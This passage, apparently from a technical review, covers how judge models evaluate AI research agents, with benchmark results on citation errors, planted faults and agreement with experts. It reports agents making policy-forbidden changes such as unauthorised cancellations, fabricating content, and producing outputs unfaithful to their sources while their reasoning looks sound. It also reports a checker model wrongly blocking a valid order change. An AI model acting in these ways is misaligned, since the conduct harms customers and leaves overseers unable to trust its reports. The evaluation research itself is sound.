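Citation errors dominated in AI-Q and MS-Agent, while fabrication dominated in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. The orchestrator wasn't always the least reliable agent. In AI-Q, it made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher. The algorithm attributes more errors to the orchestrator partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. It also stops at the first faulty agent it finds when tracing an error backward, so it can miss an earlier mistake behind the same sentence.

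Agents that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences, but AI-Q's summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62%. An evaluator with little time should therefore start with the places where an agent combines sources. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

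### Forbidden actions that judges passed

Some agents change database records as well as write reports, so an evaluator can compare a judge's verdict with the actual changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) makes this comparison using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. The study covers 2,160 episodes, each a conversation about one customer's request.

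Im scored every episode in four ways. The first, database-state scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. In the second, a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and tool calls. The third uses the same judge but also gives it the policy. The fourth is a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it and left it unchanged otherwise.

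The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with database-state scoring on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that database-state scoring marked as failures, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 episodes by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then gave several judges the full transcripts, because the first test had shortened the long ones:

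| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Database-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures, so its verdicts are nearly useless for telling good work from bad.

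The simple rule's perfect result on the 11 forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks because Im included only changes that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test because they include missing changes and changes with the wrong content or timing. The rule caught 24 of the 53. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught more wrong decisions than the rule did, but it also raised more false alarms. Using both therefore seems sensible, though Im didn't test them together.

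To apply the rule, someone must also specify beforehand whether each type of request should lead to a change. The results come from two kinds of customer service and judge models from one company, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Use code for facts that code can check

Im's results support using code to check every fact in the record that code can check, and using the judge model only for questions of meaning.

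| Question for code | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Did the agent open the cited page? | Does the page support the claim? |
| Does the quotation appear in a tool result? | Does the report keep the quotation's context? |
| Did the agent run a calculation, and does the result match the report? | Was it the right calculation? |
| Did the agent change a record? | Did the change follow the policy? |

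Code gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. It can still raise false alarms, for example when a page has moved to a new address or 0.12 appears in the report as 12%, so a judge model or a person should review the mismatches.

The judge also needs the right part of the log. Im tested safeguards in which a model checked each change before the agent made it, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one episode, the checking model repeatedly rejected a valid order change because it couldn't confirm the order's status. It had received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status was at character 950. In the retail tasks, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters. Web pages are often far longer, so a program should search the full log for relevant passages instead of cutting every result at a fixed length.

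### What written reasoning can show

A tool call in the log records something the agent did, but the written reasoning beside it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one written step at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For most of the general-purpose models, the answer rarely changed, so the removed step usually wasn't necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, depended on its steps much more. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed its answer 74–88% of the time.

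Judges have trouble telling which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured a step's importance by having the model continue many times from just before the step and from just after it, then comparing how often each set of continuations reached the model's original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps in which the model checked its work looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements.

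These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the results may not carry over to research agents. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs that reasoning to do the task. A long search may be such a task, because an agent often has to use what it found on one page to decide what to look for next.

Reasoning can also look responsible while the output departs from its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on one set of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an unfaithful output. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. A judge that reads only the reasoning could miss both problems,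 so it also needs the original instruction, the source and the output.

The judge should therefore grade the argument as written. If the asthma agent writes that it set aside a study because the sample was small, the judge can check the sample size and decide whether that is a good reason, but it can't establish that this was the agent's actual reason.

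## Testing the judge on known errors

To find out whether a judge would notice the asthma report's bad citations, a developer can test it on reports with known faults. People can identify faults in real reports by checking them against a list of criteria, or the developer can plant an error in an otherwise unchanged report and see whether the judge's score drops. Researchers published a large test of each kind in 2026, and the results seem to contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports that people had checked, but in the test with planted errors it scored the original report above the damaged copy only 32.5% of the time.

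### Real reports with human labels

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 checks. Each check consists of an agent's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 of the checks, the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging about 49,400 tokens.

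The criteria came from existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. The researchers removed about 6% of them as too ambiguous to label, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no fixed date. Two groups of people then labelled every check separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

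These are the balanced accuracies of six of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Reports, overall | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts | Coding, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
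| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |

The two human groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges did about as well as humans. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels came from their own work.

Balanced accuracy matters here because 83% of the coding checks are labeled "satisfied", so plain accuracy would overrate a judge that approved too much.

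Most judges did worse on the qualities that matter most in research. Apart from Llama, which was close to guessing, they averaged about 94% on format, 90% on numbers, 89% on facts and 88% on logic. Gemini was an exception, with its best score on logic. On facts, the judge can decide whether the report includes a required fact but can't check whether a source supports it, because it is given the question and the report but not the cited pages.

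### Accepting too little and asking for too much

Peng and colleagues read the judges' wrong verdicts and found two main types of mistake. Sometimes a judge passed an answer that only partly met a criterion. One criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because it stated that period, although some of its evidence was from outside it. At other times a judge added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, because the answer didn't call the filters a "necessary mitigation measure".

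A judge could easily make either mistake when grading the asthma report. If a criterion requires an explanation of why the studies disagree, a lenient judge might accept a sentence saying that the studies ran for different lengths of time. A strict judge might reject a good explanation because it doesn't discuss the studies' statistical methods.

A judge's strictness also depended on what it was grading. GPT-5.4 graded coding strictly and reports leniently, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of output it will grade.

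Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Sending a criterion to two models and having a person review the disagreements should therefore catch many errors that one model would miss, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Prompts, batches and votes

The researchers used a fifth of the benchmark to test common ways of running a judge, with six models other than those three. In one prompt, they told the judge to accept equivalent wording. In a stricter one, they told it to require that each check be satisfied explicitly and completely. On reports, these prompts changed scores by between −4.0 and +2.4 points, with no consistent pattern. On coding, the strict prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. The coding sample probably contained only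 about 30 unsatisfied checks, so a few verdicts could move a score by several points.

Batching means grading several criteria in one call. With four criteria per call, scores on reports changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points. Oddly, batches of three did worse than batches of four for five of the six judges, which suggests that chance had a large influence. On coding, every judge lost accuracy with batches of four or five, and Kimi lost 31.3 points with four.

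Grading four criteria per call reduces how much the judge rereads the report by about three-quarters. That may be worth the risk for reports, but the judge should grade long trajectories on one criterion per call.

Voting means asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If each vote is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, an odd number of votes $k$ gives the correct verdict with probability

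$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a judge has an 80% chance of giving a correct verdict, taking the majority of three votes raises that chance to 90%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 94%. But if the chance is 30%, three votes lower it to 22% and five lower it to 16%. Voting makes a judge more consistent, so it improves accuracy on criteria the judge usually gets right and reduces accuracy on those it usually gets wrong.

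Five votes changed scores by between −0.1 and +1.1 points on reports and between −0.1 and +4.3 on coding. More votes added little, so Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five. For GPT-OSS-120B, nine votes lowered the coding score by 3.6 points, because the model was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. Voting can help even less when the judge is as consistent as GPT-5 mini was in *Rubricon*.

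### One planted error at a time

*Time to REFLECT*, from May 2026, tests judges with 472 pairs of originals and damaged copies. In 140 pairs the error is in an agent's reasoning, in 132 it is in the agent's use of tools, and in 200 it is in the final report. The researchers made each pair in three steps:

1. They chose a step or passage from a research agent's work and checked that it didn't already contain the type of error they wanted to plant.
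2. A language model rewrote only that step or passage to add the error, keeping the text fluent and everything around it unchanged.
3. Programs removed unusable pairs, and two annotators confirmed that the error was in the copy, that it was not in the original, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86).

In one report, the edit swaps the citations of two neighbouring sentences. In another, it replaces the selenium compound selenate with selenite. A third has a grammatical mistake, "admit" for "admits". One trajectory has an invented statistic attributed to the US Congressional Budget Office, and in another the agent repeats an earlier search instead of looking for new evidence.

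The benchmark supports three judging formats. In pointwise judging, the judge has to score the original higher than a damaged copy. In pairwise judging, it has to choose the original over a damaged copy, and in ranking, it has to pick the original from among several damaged copies.

These are some of the pointwise results, with the judge reading the whole trajectory or report:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
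|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest accuracy was 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven damaged copies at once, especially for trajectories. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several attempts should therefore test it on that task as well as on pairs.

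### Judging one passage at a time

Judges did much better when they scored only the step or passage that contained the edit. The table gives the results for two judges, with and without a rubric:

| Judge and task | Whole text, no rubric | Whole text, rubric | One passage, no rubric | One passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
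| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |

A small error affects the score of a long text less than that of a paragraph. But this comparison makes judging single passages look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which passage to show. An evaluator who doesn't know where the errors are has to score every passage, and each one could produce a false alarm. Reading the whole text also worked better for some faults, such as a report that drifts off topic. It therefore makes sense to check claims passage by passage and then grade relevance and structure on the full report.

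Rubrics helped every judge tested on reports, but their effect on trajectories was mixed. When Qwen3-32B judged single reasoning steps, a rubric lowered its accuracy from 34.3% to 21.4%. Some of the benefit on reports may come from having more possible scores. A judge without a rubric gives one whole number from 1 to 10, while an average of four scores from 1 to 5 can take 17 values, which makes ties less likely.

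Having the judge write out its reasoning mainly helped stronger judges that were using a rubric on reports. For trajectories, the effect was mixed.

### Why the two tests disagree

RuVerBench gives the judge a specific criterion to check, whereas REFLECT has it score broad qualities such as coherence. Nothing in the REFLECT prompt directs the judge to the swapped citations or the wrong selenium compound.

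The failures also differ in size. An agent that fails a criterion in RuVerBench may have left out an entire comparison, while REFLECT's editor may change one letter. A judge that gives a long report 8 out of 10 both with and without a small grammatical mistake is arguably reasonable. Judges detect larger differences more easily. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, which compares complete reports by different agents, GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 92% of 160 pairs. But that test has its own bias, because the labels came from other judge models and people removed only the clearly wrong ones.

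REFLECT also counts a tie as a miss. Suppose a judge prefers the original in 40 of 100 pairs, prefers the damaged copy in 10 and gives equal scores in 50. Its reported accuracy would be 40%, although it was right in 80% of the pairs where it had a preference. Qwen3-32B's 0% for reasoning may therefore reflect ties in nearly every pair rather than a preference for the damaged versions.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and graded the answers with stated criteria from three medical benchmarks. They counted a tie as half a success, so a judge that can't tell the original answers from the altered ones scores 0.5. The best result on any of the three benchmarks was 0.599. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high didn't change the score. Ties were also the most common result when the researchers regraded 2,039 pairs with Gemini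 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2.

Clinicians reviewed a sample of these errors, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change a patient's diagnosis or management. The judges missed the errors mainly because no criterion mentioned the fact that had changed. RuVerBench's 94.7% therefore measures how well a judge applies the criteria it is given, and a high score there doesn't show that the judge will catch errors the rubric doesn't cover.

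The judge did better with added criteria for known types of error, catching 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also tried a judge that searched the web, on pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This judge caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

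### Results for newer judges

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer judges in October 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The judges graded 72 security reports, 24 correct and 48 with one planted flaw each, such as a missing or invented finding. Each judge could compare the report with a full list of the facts.

With no rubric, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports with a missing finding: 75% for Opus, 83% for Haiku and 100% for Sonnet. With six checks written by a person, Sonnet caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. With twelve checks written by Opus, Sonnet again caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones, because the checks required extras such as advice on fixing the problems. The other two judges gave similar results with each set of checks,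 so the criteria mattered far more than which of these models did the grading.

The choice of judge model can still change a score noticeably. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges graded the same saved answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. *ARE-bench* (2026) compared two later judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, on 9,874 identical checks. They agreed on 93%, and in 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it. DeepSeek is clearly stricter, but without human labels we can't tell which judge is more accurate. Scores from different judges should therefore never appear in the same ranking.

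Small judges can be fairly good at checking stated criteria. *BiArbiter* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that reached 85.8% on RuVerBench's reports, about nine points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. But weak judges tend to make one kind of mistake. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one that wrongly accepted 19.8% of items on science rubrics and wrongly rejected only 4.4%.

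### Twenty-five verdicts in a row

High accuracy on single criteria doesn't guarantee a correct result for a whole report. Suppose a judge is right on 92% of criteria, its errors are independent, and a report has 25 criteria. The chance that all 25 verdicts are right is

$$0.92^{25} \approx 0.12$$

The judge makes two mistakes per report on average. At 94.7% accuracy, the chance of getting every verdict in a report right is still only 26%. To do that on 90% of reports, the judge would need to be right on about 99.6% of criteria.

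Real errors aren't fully independent. If they cluster in a few difficult reports, more of the other reports will be judged without error. The calculation still shows that the effect of judge errors depends on how the score is used. Two mistakes in 25 verdicts may hardly change an average, particularly if one is too generous and the other too harsh. But if a report must pass every criterion, a single wrong rejection fails it. Ten checks that each wrongly reject 5% of sound reports would together pass only about 60% of them, as Asgari and colleagues point out.

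Allowing one failed check per report raised the share of correct reports that passed a set of Opus-written checks from 5.6% to 69.4%. A developer could apply the same tolerance to minor criteria, but it shouldn't excuse a failure on an essential one.

### When most flags are false

Now suppose that a judge looks for serious faults in 10,000 reports, of which 1% are faulty. It catches 90% of the faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

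| | Reports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r c}{r c + (1-r) f}$$

where $r$ is the share of reports that are faulty, $c$ is the share of faulty reports that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of sound reports that it flags. If 10% of the reports were faulty, the same judge's flags would be right two-thirds of the time. With 1% faulty, half of the flags would be right only if the judge flagged no more than about 0.9% of sound reports.

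The best judge therefore depends on how common faults are and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose judge A catches 95% of faulty reports and flags 10% of sound ones, while judge B catches 80% and flags 1%. On these 10,000 reports, A finds 15 more faulty reports than B but produces 891 more false flags. Judge A may be worth the extra work for medical advice. For routine market reports, reviewers would probably stop reading its flags carefully.

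### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to look for faults such as false claims, shallow reasoning and poor handling of student safety, and human analysts review the flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second judge model didn't confirm 94% of them. On one day, an upgrade to a judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, although the products hadn't become less accurate.

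The second judge could have been wrong, so the team also audited flags on 2,482 artificial test cases. The 21 judges had raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 of them (0.6%) were right.

The team made three changes:

- It chose a separate judge model for each type of fault from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.
- It rewrote many rubrics so that only clear or widespread faults counted as failures.
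- For most faults, it ran the same judge three to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer. The runs stopped at the first pass, so most answers needed only about one.

The new system raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 of them (48.9%) were right. It raised far fewer false flags and found more real faults than the old system. To check that the new judges hadn't become too lenient, the team wrote 570 answers with severe, obvious faults, and the judges caught all of them.

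Unlike majority voting, requiring unanimous failure deliberately favours passing. If runs were independent, using three would cut a 5% false-flag rate to about 0.01%, but would also lower a 90% catch rate to 73%. In practice, runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. For three of MagicSchool's judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. The judge for incomplete answers required all five runs to fail an answer, and all 20 of its remaining flags were false. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes helped most, but they didn't test each change separately.

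The judges' results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases, because the team adjusted the judges using the same 2,482 cases. The two audits also used different methods. The severe cases don't show how many moderate faults the judges now miss, which matters particularly for analytical depth. The judge for shallow answers used to flag 54.7% of the test cases and now flags 0.12%. It caught all 29 severely shallow answers, but an answer that lists conflicting studies without explaining them might well pass.

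### A test set for the asthma report

A test set for the congestion-charge report should start from a corrected version, so that the judge's flags don't refer to faults that were already there. In this version, every claim has a supporting citation. The report explains that the studies that found no change followed children for a shorter time, and it concludes that the charge may reduce asthma after several years. Each copy then has one change:

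| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The fall in admissions becomes 21% instead of 12%. | The check of the figure against its source fails. |
| Two neighbouring citations swap places. | The citation checks for both claims fail. |
| A news story based on the press release replaces one of the only two independent studies. | The criterion for independent evidence fails. |
| "May reduce asthma after several years" becomes "reduces asthma". | The criterion for limiting the conclusion fails. |
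| The explanation of the conflicting findings disappears. | The criterion for explaining the conflict fails. |
| The report states that the studies with no change followed children for longer. | The check of the explanation against the studies fails. |
| The report claims that the agent analyzed admissions data itself. | The check against the trajectory fails. |
| Three sentences have new wording but the same meaning. | Nothing changes. |
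| The report adds a surprising but well-supported finding. | Nothing changes. |

During the test, the judge needs the same material it will have in real use. It should fail the output on the criterion that the known error violates, because a lower overall score could be a coincidence. The two harmless changes measure how often the judge flags errors that aren't there, and the paired style test measures false flags caused by layout.

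One report is too few. Twenty corrected reports on different topics would give a set of 140 faulty copies and 60 sound versions, including the originals. A person should confirm that each edit had its intended effect. The set needs sound reports to expose a judge that rejects almost everything. One rubric that Asgari and colleagues tested did this, yet it would have been 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed. The developer should therefore record separately the share of faulty reports caught and the share of sound reports passed.

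Even perfect test results leave the judge's error rates uncertain. If the judge catches all 20 copies with a particular error, the 95% interval for its true catch rate extends down to about 83%. If it flags none of the 60 sound versions, its true false-flag rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, most flags would be false if only 1% of reports were faulty. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 370 sound reports with no false flags. Copies of the same report also aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

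When the judge rejects a sound report, the developer can find which criteria are responsible by dividing the blame equally among those the report failed. If it failed only one, that criterion gets all the blame, and if it failed three, each gets a third. Asgari and colleagues prove that this division is fair when a report has to pass every criterion. Adding up the shares across sound reports shows which criteria to rewrite, and doing the same for faulty reports shows which criteria to keep.

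A person should approve any changes a model makes to the rubric. When Asgari and colleagues let a model revise a good rubric without labelled examples, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. The developer should set aside half of the test set until the criteria and prompt are final, and run the whole set again whenever the judge model changes.

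## Comparing the judge with experts

A judge that catches every planted error can still be bad at assessing how useful a report is. Developers can't plant every weakness that an asthma researcher would notice in the report on the congestion charge, so they also compare the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on real reports.

High agreement is good evidence that the judge can stand in for those experts on similar reports. It doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because a judge and an expert can both miss a bad citation or both score a report too highly because it sounds confident. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the judge may be wrong, the experts may be wrong, or the experts may want different things from a report. To interpret either result, you need to know how often the experts agree with each other.

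### Five experts and six research systems

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions from real users. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores: answer recall (the share of expected points it covers), answer relevance (the share of its paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall. The overall score is the average of the four.

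Five experts, four at doctoral level and one with a master's degree, read reports in sets of three and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 sets produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts graded each pair. The judge almost never gives two reports the same score, so the researchers counted a small difference as a tie and chose the cutoff so that the judge had about as many ties as the experts.

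In March 2026, they reported that the experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. With 600 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of at least four points, so the judge did about as well as another expert. But neither figure is high, and the judge's results on single reports were worse than its results on whole systems:

| Judge compared with experts | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
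|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a pair | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Kendall's correlation across six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The same, without the Elicit system | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's correlation on single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The judge ranked Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all the reports to a common format made Elicit's harder to read. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so one misplaced item can change the correlation drastically, as in DRBench Pro's comparison with experts.

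The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement if only one expert declared a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that giving such pairs half credit raises the rate to 82.9%. But even if all the remaining 45% of pairs got half credit, the rate would only reach 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a different calculation.

Changing the judge made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 51.5–57.1% of pairs.

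### Similar systems are harder to compare

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| One strong and one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

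The same judge could therefore appear excellent or poor depending on which systems it is tested on. A developer choosing between two versions of one agent faces a comparison like that in the bottom row, so a result like that in the top row would be misleadingly encouraging.

Whether to measure agreement on single reports or on averages should also depend on how the score will be used. A company choosing which agent to buy needs a judge that ranks agents correctly by their average scores. The 0.25 correlation is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on the asthma report, because they need the judge to be right about that particular report.

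### Grading one quality at a time

An expert's overall preference between two reports is a poor test of a judge's score for one quality. An expert may prefer one asthma report because it explains the conflicting studies, even though another has better citations. If the judge gives the second report a higher citation score, that score conflicts with the expert's preference but may still be correct.

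Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts grade each quality separately before they ranked the reports. They did this with two groups. The "near-experts" were four of the five annotators, who each chose five benchmark questions in or close to their field. The "deep experts" were all five, who each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge's score for a quality agreed with the expert's overall preference and with the expert's grade for the same quality:

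| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Agreement on answer recall more than doubled, but agreement on citation precision hardly changed. One reason may be that the experts chose which claims to check, so they often checked different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. Their verdicts on whether a claim had full support matched the judge's in 69% of cases, and their verdicts on individual citations matched in 75%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient.

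Separate grades take longer, about 90 minutes for three reports, but they are worthwhile if the developer wants to know which of the judge's scores to trust. They may also be more consistent, since RuVerBench's annotators, who checked one criterion at a time, agreed with each other far more often than these experts did on overall preference.

### Near-experts and deep experts

The judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs (correlation 0.50) and with deep experts' on 57.3% (correlation 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet match someone who knows the topic thoroughly.

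This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two groups graded only 60 and 75 pairs, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also graded different questions, and the second group graded another system in place of Elicit. On answer relevance, the judge agreed with deep experts more often than with near-experts.

The choice of graders should depend on what the score is for. An asthma epidemiologist is the right person to judge whether the report omits an important study. A city official who regularly reads research may be better at judging whether the report helps with a decision. If both grade it, their verdicts should stay separate, because an average wouldn't represent either grader's view.

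### Blind grading and approving a shown verdict

Some studies report much higher agreement because they ask people an easier question. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked the judge they used to evaluate their research agent. Five annotators read ten pairs of reports, each made up of a report under test and a reference report. For each of 254 criteria, they saw the judge's score and reasoning and marked them as reasonable or unreasonable.

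The annotators called 97.5% of the verdicts reasonable, and all five approved the verdict on 88.6% of criteria. "Reasonable" is a much lower standard than "what I would have chosen", so these figures and the 51.6% in Hwang and colleagues' study can both be true. Someone who would have given the asthma report 5 out of 10 for depth might accept either a 4 or a 7 as reasonable. A blind grader has to choose a score or a winner, and that choice can differ from the judge's.

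Seeing the verdict can also change what annotators look for, because the judge's explanation directs them to the passages that support its score. Agreeing is also easier than finding a flaw. An annotator who reads "the report explains the conflicting findings well" may find the relevant paragraph and accept the score without noticing that the paragraph contradicts one of the cited studies.

The five annotators hardly ever agreed on which verdicts were bad. They made 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, so at most three criteria drew an objection from more than one person. If each annotator had objected to a random 2.5% of verdicts, all five would have approved about 88% of criteria, almost exactly the observed share. Shi and colleagues also report 0.95 for Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, but that agreement consists almost entirely of approvals.

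Hwang and colleagues' experts also changed their minds when they saw a judge's reasoning. The experts first marked irrelevant passages without seeing the judge's answers. They then reviewed 151 disagreements with the judge and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The judge's reasoning may have revealed real oversights or may just have been persuasive.

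A stronger version of Shi and colleagues' check would ask annotators for their own verdict before showing them the judge's, and would include some deliberately wrong scores with plausible explanations. If annotators approved 90% of the wrong scores, a 97.5% approval rate for the real ones would be very weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Specialists and known answers

It is easier to tell whether people who change their minds are learning or being misled when the correct answer is known. *DeepFact* (March 2026) hid claims with known answers among those it gave to specialists. Each specialist had published at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the relevant field. The specialists proposed research questions, chose the reports they felt most confident about checking, and labelled claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

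A quarter of the claims the specialists received had known answers. Most of these were claims from real reports that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that their citations clearly supported. The specialists knew the task included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

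The specialists, working alone, correctly labelled 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8%). Of the 143 claims, 120 were altered, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists missed at least 33 of those 120 errors. Expert labels can therefore be wrong even when the question has a definite answer, and a judge that disagrees with them may be right.

The specialists then audited the work of three AI agents, one per round. They saw an agent's verdict and evidence and changed the existing label only if the agent's case was stronger:

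| Round | Agent whose work the specialists audited | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 60.8% |
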